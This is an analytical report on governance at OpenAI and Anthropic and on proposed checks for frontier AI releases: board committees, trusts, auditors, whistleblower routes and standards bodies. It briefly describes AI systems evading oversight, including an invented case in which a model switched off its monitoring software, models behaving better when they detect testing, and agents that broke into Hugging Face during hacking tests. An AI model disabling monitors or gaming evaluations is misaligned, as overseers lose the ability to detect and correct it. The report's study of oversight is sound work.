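The OpenAI Foundation committed to Delaware that, within a year, at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board. Christiano satisfies this commitment because he is only an observer on that board. California's memorandum is less clear. It calls for "at least one current NFP director", besides the chair, to serve only on the board of the NFP (the non-profit). If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. If it means anyone on the Foundation's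 board at the deadline, he does count. The second reading seems more sensible, since the aim was to have directors with a single loyalty. The Foundation also linked his appointment to its commitments to both states.

OpenAI's company also promised to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due in late October 2026, if the year is counted from the restructuring. Not For Private Gain had found no report by September, and the company appears not to have published one by early December. The group wants the company to confirm in the report that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing. But the memorandum lets the company decide almost all of the contents, so it could devote most of the report to the Foundation's grants.

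### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a Texas law academic, told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

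Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

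The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026). Nothing suggests that the job affected his decisions as a trustee. But if trustees can move straight into senior jobs at the company, having no financial stake in it while in office protects their independence less than it seems to.

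The trustees' single share lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' company also holds one share, which elects the other three and carries 50.1% of the general vote, however much new stock is issued. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how the founders' share is voted. If most of the founders can't agree, that share is voted in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so those votes matter mainly when the founders disagree.

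The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date.

Founder control of this kind is common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual in letting people with no money at stake choose most of the board.

That majority can disappear when a seat is vacant. Anthropic's prospectus describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized" members, which means a majority of the seats, whether or not they are filled. In April 2026, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted, the company announced that directors chosen by the trust outnumbered the rest. By early October one of the trust's four seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas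 Narasimhan) and three chosen by shareholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties.

For at least a while, Dario Amodei had the deciding vote on a board that was supposed to have an independent majority. The trustees could have restored their majority at any point by filling the vacant seat. The rule on ties may have changed since then, as loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again before listing.

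### What the trustees and the board can do about a release

Anthropic describes the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The check is indirect, since the trustees influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Under the prospectus, they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

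Trustees receive advance notice of certain key actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the lawyers who designed the trust wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Outsiders could not tell whether releasing a model was one of those actions. Four days before the prospectus came out, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the terms governing the trust were still undisclosed.

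Anthropic's directors have more power than the trustees, because a majority of them could order executives to hold back a model. But Frazier had seen no explicit rule that a dangerous release must go to the directors. Without one, directors who want to stop a release have to hear about it, arrange a meeting and win a vote before the launch. OpenAI, by contrast, is supposed to get its safety committee's approval first.

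### Who can end or rewrite the trust

Fortune reported in June 2026 that Fried and Reiter had found that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Fried and Reiter thought this made Anthropic a better model than OpenAI, because investors could end the trust if the trustees did something disastrous. The same provision is the main weakness for anyone who wants the trustees to withstand investors.

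Loops found that the mechanism was not in the company's charter. The charter allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one, but only if the trustees and large majorities of several classes of shareholder agreed. Any way of ending the trust against the trustees' wishes therefore had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

The stock market listing changed who could use such a power. With 50.1% of the general vote, the founders can probably block any attempt by outside investors to use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders will get a separate class of share with votes on only a few matters. Stokel-Walker also found that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties.

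The employees' vote could protect the trustees from the founders, especially if staff were worried about safety and the founders were not. But many employees own valuable shares, and in 2023 most of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board. The trust would be weakest if Anthropic's founders and employees both wanted to move faster than the trustees would allow, which is also when an outside check would be most useful.

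Mowshowitz expects the trust to gain power as founders leave, and eventually to run the company. The most important thing today's trustees do may therefore be to choose their successors.

### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American AI companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

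Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the essay followed one in September calling for a slowdown in AI development. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. This was a more costly step than Mowshowitz had expected a month earlier, when he took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

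Amodei's announcement of the delay begins "We recently decided", and the passage does not mention the board or the trust. "We" could mean the executives alone, or executives who had first asked the directors. The trustees may also have been involved, since Kahn describes them as advising Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, particularly those involving AI's risks. The directors probably at least knew, because a company preparing to sell shares would normally discuss a six-week delay to its next main product with its board and lawyers. That would not show that the directors made the decision.

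Whoever decided, the delay is evidence that Anthropic's chief executive was willing to wait, but it is weak evidence on whether anyone could have forced him to. Kolter's two formal requests are better evidence of a check on executives, although the executives apparently didn't resist them.

Founder control may have made the delay easier, because ordinary shareholders could not have voted it down and no hostile investor could have threatened to replace Amodei. Shareholders would have equally little power over founders who wanted to skip a safety test.

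### How defenders and critics read the two structures

Jennings described the OpenAI agreements as a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that they protected the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mainly handing out grants. Not For Private Gain describes the final deal as a substantial improvement on the first one, but the whole restructuring as a major loss for the public. Aprill's view is compatible with that criticism, because she compared the deal with OpenAI's earlier proposals, while the criticism compares it with the structure it replaced.

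Aprill was less confident about how the arrangement works in practice. She pointed out that companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves. She also doubted that directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards could ignore the money, saying "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust see it as a way to give experts in AI and ethics power over the board while the company still raises money from investors. Popular AI says the new share structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, though it concentrates decisions in a small group. Frazier called the trust "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also a gamble on the character of five people.

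Mowshowitz makes the sharper criticism that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The backgrounds of the four current trustees support this. They know about global health, national security, economics and physics, but none made a career in AI safety. Tallarita's argument for "cognitive distance" is a partial defence, since outsiders may notice what AI developers take for granted. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following evidence even when it went against the prevailing view in his field. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and people can judge character and independence without being able to understand a safety test. It would be harder for them to judge whether those directors were asking the right questions about safety tests.

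OpenAI's safety committee includes two respected AI researchers and has explicit power over releases, but it answers to a charity whose wealth depends heavily on the company's success. Anthropic's trustees have less of this conflict of interest, but they are further from decisions about releases.

### A rival launches next week

In an invented case, it is Monday and the chief executive wants to release a model on Friday. The model has passed all the company's risk thresholds, but in some tests it switched off the software monitoring it, and the safety staff want six more weeks to find out why. A competitor plans to launch a similar model the following Wednesday.

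At OpenAI, Sam Altman could decide to release the model despite the staff's objection. If the safety committee's briefing includes the staff's concerns, the committee can order a delay even though the model passed its thresholds. If the briefing mentions only the thresholds, the committee may approve the release without knowing that staff objected.

Executives could not properly argue that waiting would cost OpenAI customers, because only the mission counts. But they might make nearly the same argument by saying that the rival's model is less safe and that humanity would be better off if people used OpenAI's. The committee would have a few days to judge whether this was true. Someone could also cite the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does.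 OpenAI has said little publicly about how it would apply that promise, so it probably wouldn't settle the matter in time.

The committee's order to wait would be most effective if executives obeyed it willingly. If they ignored it, the Foundation could enforce its contract or replace the company's directors, and California could go to court. Any of these steps might take longer than a week, and Altman's supporters could again threaten to leave.

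Under the Anthropic policy that SaferAI studied in late 2025, Dario Amodei and the designated safety officer would make the decision. If they chose to release, staff could take their worries to the trustees. The trustees could not order a delay, but they could advise Amodei to wait or ask the directors they had chosen to step in. They could also replace directors who refused to act, though finding good replacements in four days would be very difficult.

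The board itself would therefore have to stop the release, which takes four of seven votes. If the founders' three directors all sided with the chief executive, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote for delay.

The table shows how much this could matter. It assumes that OpenAI's committee has five members and needs three votes, that each independent member is equally likely to vote for delay, and that members decide separately. For Anthropic's full board, the chance of a delay is each member's chance of voting for it raised to the fourth power. If each member's chance is 80%, the chance of a delay is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

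| Chance that each independent member votes for delay | OpenAI's committee orders a delay | Anthropic's full board orders a delay | Anthropic's board with one trust seat vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0% |
| 80% | 94% | 41% | 0% |
| 90% | 99% | 66% | 0% |

The last column is zero because a three-to-three vote is a tie, which the chief executive would break under the charter that applied before the listing.

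These numbers exaggerate the difference in some ways. Directors talk to each other, so one could persuade the other three. The founders' directors might also vote for delay, and Amodei's decision in November makes that more plausible. OpenAI's committee would be much less likely to order a delay if its members deferred to executives. If each had only a 20% chance of voting for delay, the committee would order one about 6% of the time. All the figures assume that the warning has already arrived, which the Hugging Face incident gives good reason to doubt.

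Anthropic could narrow the gap without giving the trustees any new powers. Its board could form a committee of the four directors chosen by the trust and let any three of them delay a release. If each had an 80% chance of voting for delay, the committee would order a delay 82% of the time, about twice as often as the full board. Anthropic would need to write this committee into its charter, because otherwise a majority of the full board could abolish it before it could delay a release.

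## Independent auditors, staff for directors and other proposed checks

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the six companies that signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026, have already promised to form independent board committees to oversee AI safety. A committee can act only on what it learns, so most proposals for better oversight concern the people who would keep directors informed.

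### The White House Accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to four layers of checks. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially where it might help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

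A committee with several sources of information can compare them. For example, if the internal team reports that monitoring covers every test but the outside auditor finds a gap, the directors know to ask why the two accounts differ.

The auditor's job is narrow. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, under which the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company could pass even if its controls were intended to cover too little. For example, OpenAI's monitoring software was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face hack. If OpenAI had never meant the software to cover those tests, an auditor could have found nothing wrong with it.

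The accord originally had no deadlines. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee should aim to meet to review compliance. *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) reports that the December deadline also covers plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

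Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that audits have no completion deadline. A company could hire its auditor on December 31 and hold its committee meeting in January with no audit to discuss.

The accord is voluntary, and nobody can punish a company for missing the deadlines. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. A broken promise might still matter in court, because California's case against OpenAI relies partly on what the company told the public about its safeguards.

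The committee's power to act on a bad report depends on the company. It must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the accord gives it no explicit right to halt a release. OpenAI's safety committee already has that right. At the other companies, the full board could delegate it, or the committee could try to persuade the executives. A written report gives directors a reason to act, since shareholders could later use it as evidence that the directors knowingly ignored a warning.

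The committee's independence is also uncertain at Meta and SpaceX, where a founder controls the votes and could remove a member for insisting on a delay, even if that member met every normal test of independence.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The company chooses its own auditor under the accord and will presumably pay for the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help a company design its controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of the assessment. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors, but the gap she describes is real.

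Auditors have no agreed standard to apply. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop one, but their auditors will start work before it exists. Desai mentions an early attempt by the American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC, which combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This should help businesses decide which agents to buy, but judging whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon is a different and much harder job.

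Payment creates a problem even for a well-qualified auditor. An auditor who has found something serious can report it plainly or soften the report. Softening it pays if:

*d* × *F* > *e* × *L*

Here *d* is the chance that the client drops an auditor for an honest report, *F* is the value of the future work the auditor would lose, *e* is the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and *L* is the loss the auditor would suffer from exposure.

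Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor's future work for a company is worth $30 million and an honest report carries a 40% risk of dismissal. Honesty then costs the auditor $12 million on average. If a softened report has a 5% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost $100 million, softening costs $5 million on average. Many auditors would report honestly anyway, but they would give up an average of $7 million by doing so.

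The best evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to hire and pay the people who audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment run with the state regulator at 473 plants. For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer expect a favorable report.

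*Who Can Say No?* proposes something similar for AI, with the companies paying into a common fund that an independent body would manage. The experiment is encouraging, but it changed several things at once, so pooled payment may not be the only cause of the results. Pollution measurements are also easy to repeat, whereas two teams testing the same AI model might honestly disagree about how dangerous it is.

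### What changed after Enron

Enron, an American energy company that hid its debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. The total was only about half a percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the Houston partners who managed the account. Andersen approved Enron's financial statements. Enron collapsed in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

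Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed each of the auditor's incentives. Management can no longer easily dismiss a difficult auditor, because an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the audit firm. EY, itself one of the largest audit firms, says the committee must monitor the auditor's independence and qualifications, among other things. Auditors may no longer do most kinds of consulting for companies they audit, so they have less future work to lose.

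The act also created a public watchdog, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them. This made exposure more likely and more expensive. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through compulsory fees, so no single company can cut off its money. Suppose that, in the invented example, these reforms cut the risk of dismissal to 10%, halved the value of future work and raised the chance of exposure to 20%. Honesty would then cost $1.5 million, and softening would cost $20 million.

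The act also limits personal relationships between auditors and executives. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years. An audit firm generally can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. Chief executives and finance chiefs must also certify the accounts personally and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The accord has no comparable rules.

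Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 papers and found signs that financial reporting had improved. They could not be sure that the act was responsible, since it applied to almost every listed company at once and much else was changing. Some narrower studies avoid this problem. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared small companies above and below the size at which they had to assess their own financial controls. The requirement made companies report their earnings more cautiously, but it was expensive and reduced the value of small companies overall.

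The inspections seem to have been particularly useful. Some countries barred the PCAOB from inspecting local firms that audited companies listed in the United States, so *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) could compare auditors who were open to inspection with auditors who were not. Those who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the act. These firms had tended to do worse work than those that stayed, and their former clients moved to stricter auditors.

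In 2023, the PCAOB still found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it examined, although it deliberately looks at risky ones. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, also compromised the PCAOB's inspections by hiring people from the regulator and obtaining confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams.

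### Why the lessons may not carry over to AI

The most important difference from financial audits is that bad AI audits may never come to light. A company that invents profits eventually runs out of cash, and investigators can then ask what its auditor missed, but a company could release ten badly tested AI models without causing a visible disaster. Its auditor would look careful, and the next client might hire that auditor for being quick. In the auditor's calculation, *e* could stay close to zero for years.

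An audit firm that specialises in frontier models also has perhaps a dozen possible clients, who talk to each other, so losing one would hurt it more than it would hurt a large accounting firm with thousands. Many qualified auditors have worked for an AI company or may want to later, so even a pooled fund would leave them with a reason to avoid antagonising AI companies.

An annual audit suits accounts, which cover a fixed period, but an AI company can change its model, safeguards and tests several times in a few months. The model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Auditors would therefore have to check continuously and examine the company's raw records, as well as run their own tests.

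Investors rely on audited accounts and can sell their shares if an audit looks weak. The people most exposed to a dangerous AI model may not know an audit exists, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. Business customers could ask for the results, but would mostly care about risks to themselves.

Despite these differences, the accounting reforms can serve as a model. Rules about who hires the auditor, what else the auditor may sell the client and how soon auditors may take jobs there would work much the same way at an AI company. The problems are mainly with inspection, because an inspector needs an agreed idea of what a good AI audit looks like.

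### Internal auditors who report to the board

Unlike outside auditors, who only visit, internal auditors work at the company all year and can notice when staff stop following a rule. At an AI company, they might check whether staff followed up on every serious alert, or whether the test results given to directors matched the raw data.

The fraud at WorldCom, a telephone company, shows why internal auditors need a direct route to the board. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, and her team found that the company was recording billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments, which inflated its profits. The finance chief, who was behind the fraud, asked her to postpone the work. She went to the chair of the audit committee instead, and within weeks WorldCom admitted to misstating $3.8 billion. Arthur Andersen, which was also WorldCom's outside auditor, had missed the fraud.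 But Cooper was unusually determined, and a system of oversight shouldn't rely on internal auditors being like her.

A head of internal audit whose bonus depends on the chief executive could easily delay a finding for months by deciding that it needs more work. The board can reduce this risk by controlling the audit head's appointment and pay. The IIA (2022), the professional body for internal auditors, argued that directors should approve both, just as they do for the outside auditor.

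Auditors can also lose their independence when they want promotion. Many companies use internal audit to train future managers, who then have to criticise the departments they hope to join. Christ, Masli, Sharp and Wood (2015) found that companies that rotated staff through internal audit this way had less reliable accounts. Auditors at an AI company who held valuable company shares would face the same kind of pressure. The accord's internal team could become a real internal audit department, but the companies have not promised that directors will choose its head.

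### Staff and lawyers for directors

Five directors who each spend 30 days a year on a safety committee give it 150 working days in total. A staff of eight, each working 220 days a year, would add 1,760. Even at $1 million each, the staff would cost $8 million a year, which is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size.

Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon, two American law professors, made the general case for this in *Board 3.0* (2019). They described today's boards of part-time independent directors as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". They proposed adding a few directors with far more time, whose main job would be to check the company's strategy. These directors would sit on their own committee and have a permanent staff of analysts, so they would depend less on management for information.

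Gilson and Gordon took the idea from private equity firms, which buy whole companies and put well-prepared directors on their boards. Acharya, Kehoe and Reyner (2009) interviewed 20 people who had served on the boards of both listed and private equity-owned companies in Britain. Fifteen thought the private equity boards clearly added more value, and none preferred the listed companies' boards. The study reports the opinions of a small sample, and "value" meant business performance.

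The proposal's pay plan could backfire at an AI company. Gilson and Gordon wanted to pay the new directors largely in long-term shares, as private equity firms do, to make them care about results. On a safety committee, those shares would give members a reason to resist a costly delay, so an AI company should adopt the proposed staff support and time commitment but not the pay plan.

Separate lawyers matter when directors ask whether they can delay a release or dismiss the chief executive, because the company's own lawyers may have recently advised that executive. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets audit committees hire their own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. An AI safety committee could have the same right, with a budget that executives can't reduce.

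Staff can also become a new filter between directors and the rest of the company. They might soften bad news because they want jobs in management or because they have become friendly with the researchers they see every day. Limiting how long staff serve and letting directors talk to researchers without staff present would help.

### Ethics boards with binding powers

Even a well-staffed board of directors is responsible for the company, and its members may think that a risky release is good for it. A separate ethics board could represent outsiders without having to protect the business. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers the main choices in setting one up, including its responsibilities, legal form, members, decision-making process and resources. A company could make the ethics board part of its own structure or a separate organisation, and could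 treat its decisions as advice or agree to follow them.

Boards that can only give advice have a poor record. Google announced an outside AI council in March 2019 and closed it just over a week later, after employees objected to some of the members. In 2022, the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted against even a limited police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. Weeks later, Axon announced plans to develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The public resignations worked when the vote had not, but members who have resigned cannot apply that pressure again.

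Meta's Oversight Board has more power, because Meta agreed to obey its decisions on whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram, and funded it through a trust that Meta can't simply empty. The board's broader recommendations are only advice. A wrong decision about one post does Meta very little harm, so the board's success there doesn't show that an AI company would obey an order to hold back its main product for six weeks.

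A binding ethics board would therefore need a contract or a charter provision, as OpenAI's safety committee does. Executives could still weaken it by choosing agreeable members or by limiting the questions it may consider, for instance to new releases. A binding board would also make responsibility less clear, because directors might stop looking closely at risks the ethics board was supposed to handle.

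### Directors chosen by the public or the state

Another way to represent outsiders is to put them on the board itself. A government could appoint one or two directors, voters could elect them, or officials could choose them at random from qualified volunteers, much as courts choose juries. German employees already elect some of their companies' directors, but no large AI company gives the general public a vote.

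The US president could once appoint five of the 18 directors of Fannie Mae, a private company that buys mortgages from banks. These appointees did not prevent serious accounting problems, which a regulator found in 2004 and which led the company to correct its past profits by about $6 billion. They were a minority on the board and served one-year terms, and some presidents used the posts to reward political supporters.

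If an AI company's board had seven members, one public director could ask questions and record an objection but would need three allies to block a decision. Confidentiality would normally prevent that director from telling the public what the board had decided. The main benefit might be better access to information, particularly if the director could report serious dangers to a regulator.

The government may not want caution either. It buys AI for the military and wants American companies to stay ahead of China, so a director it appointed could press for a faster release. A director elected by the public would be harder for officials to control, but few people would vote and the companies could pay for advertising. Choosing a director by lot from qualified people avoids an election campaign, but the person chosen would have very little public backing in a dispute with a popular founder.

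### A protected route for employees

Employees often know about wrongdoing before any formal monitor does. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, auditors 10% and the main financial regulator 7%. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their responsibilities changed.

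Those figures support giving staff a way to reach directors without going through their managers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires audit committees to accept anonymous complaints about accounting, and California now requires something similar for catastrophic AI risks. An AI company could go further by sending each complaint immediately to the committee's chair and its outside lawyers. The committee would have to answer in writing within, say, two weeks. Under this arrangement, the two OpenAI employees who reportedly emailed executives about poor monitoring could have sent the same message to Zico Kolter.

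A large number of internal complaints may be a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020) examined records from internal reporting systems at American companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. A board that treats a rise in reports as bad news will give managers a reason to discourage reporting.

Anonymity is hard to preserve at an AI company. If only six people saw a test result, executives can probably guess who complained. The company can also undermine the system by letting its own legal department decide which messages are serious. And employees disagree about risk, so some of the concerns directors hear would be mistaken, and they would need staff who could tell which ones.

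### Published decisions and the power to stop

After a serious mistake, it can be hard to find out who made the decision. OpenAI has not named the people who restarted its hacking tests on July 7, four days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that AI companies record such decisions in a register before acting on them. Each entry would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The company would add the outcome later.

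An entry for July 7 might have named the executive who approved the restart and shown whether anyone had mentioned the message board. An outside supervisor would read the whole entry, while the public would see a summary without the names of junior staff who objected. Anyone who overrode a warning would have to give written reasons, which could make them pause, though a confident executive might sign without hesitation.

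The register would have to cover decisions made long before a release, such as which safety tests to run or which incidents to call minor. Otherwise, companies could carefully record a final approval that came after the real choice, or write down objections only when it was too late to act on them. *Who Can Say No?* therefore recommends publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge. The number of releases stopped is less useful, since a company that listens to objections early may rarely need to stop one.

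Naming the people who make decisions can lead them to protect themselves from blame. *Who Can Say No?* gives the example of surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing to operate on very sick patients. AI executives might similarly avoid reasonable risks, or let a subordinate sign. Reviewing how someone made a decision, and not only how it turned out, should reduce this problem. Three of the four people who wrote the paper work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the idea. The paper's fifty historical comparisons, from football referees to bank supervisors, illustrate the proposal well but don't test it.

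A register can't stop anything by itself. The same paper recommends a supervisor inside each company who could halt large training runs, releases of highly capable models and agents running outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would take a concern to a senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but neither has given the evaluators the power to halt these activities.

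Bank supervisors have similar powers but don't always use them. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in March 2023. An AI supervisor might be equally reluctant to stop a release worth billions of dollars, especially if the evidence was uncertain. The company could also define the triggers so narrowly that no model ever met them. *Who Can Say No?* suggests asking who can dismiss the supervisor, which is a good test for most of these proposals.

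A simpler part of the plan is for the company to publish how long it took to build each new model and how long independent reviewers needed to check it. If building takes four months and checking takes six, and the company starts each model as soon as it finishes the last, the reviews will fall two months further behind with each model. Directors could see from the published figures that the reviewers weren't keeping up. A company can start publishing these figures without anyone else's agreement, though they wouldn't prove that any model was safe, because a long review can still miss something.

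### The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Most of these checks would work better with a common standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a body to write AI safety standards without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the head of the administration's task force may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation, so the administration seems open to the general idea.

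The companies have some good arguments. Their staff understand the models better than most officials do, and they can rewrite a standard in weeks when a new danger appears. The standard would also give auditors a benchmark and let directors compare their company with its competitors. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes the accord as a largely positive step towards self-regulation that leaves questions unanswered.

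The obvious objection is that the industry would be supervising itself. Firms that review one another have a reason to be lenient, because a competitor they fail may later review them. Large audit firms reviewed one another's work until 2002. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review around the start of that year, weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, and Congress gave the job of reviewing audit firms to the PCAOB soon afterwards.

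Nuclear power is a better precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares its ratings with the industry's chief executives. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credited it with real improvements. Each company knew that an accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry, and AI companies may see that they share a similar risk after a disaster. But the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. Management changed only after the government regulator closed the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

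Self-regulation therefore seems to work best when a government can step in if it fails. American stockbrokers have their own regulatory body, for example, but a federal agency must approve its rules, and brokers generally have to join. The planned AI body would have neither feature. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are not among the companies reported to be creating it, and a member that disliked a standard could presumably leave.

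The standards body's founders could still make it more credible. *Who Can Say No?* outlines an independent body that would give no seat to any AI company under review and get no more than 20% of its money from any one contributor. Under that limit, a standards body would need at least five contributors, so the three founders couldn't pay for it alone. Publishing the names of companies that fail would also help. If the founders write the standards themselves, they will be tempted to require roughly what they already do.

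The proposals treat different failures, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Proposal | Failure it treats | Evidence from other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor hired by the company | Directors hear only management's account of its controls | Mixed. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts |
| Pooled pay for auditors, and inspections of their work | Auditors go easy on clients to keep them | Good, from pollution audits in Gujarat and inspections by the PCAOB |
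| Internal audit reporting to the board | Executives hold back bad news | WorldCom is a strong example, but only one case |
| Full-time staff and separate lawyers for directors | Part-time directors can't check what executives tell them | Limited, mainly the opinions of private equity directors |
| Ethics board with binding powers | Directors put the company ahead of outsiders | Meta obeys its board on single posts. Advisory boards at Google and Axon did badly |
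| Directors chosen by the public or the state | Nobody on the board answers to the public | Discouraging at Fannie Mae |
| Protected route for employees | Staff are afraid to speak, or managers filter what they say | Good. Employees exposed more frauds than auditors did |
| Decision register | Nobody can tell who approved a risk or overrode a warning | Historical comparisons only |
| Supervisor who can stop a release | Monitors can warn but not act | Mixed. Bank supervisors have the power but may not use it |
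| Industry standards body | Each company sets its own pass mark | Better in nuclear power, which had a regulator behind it, than in accounting |
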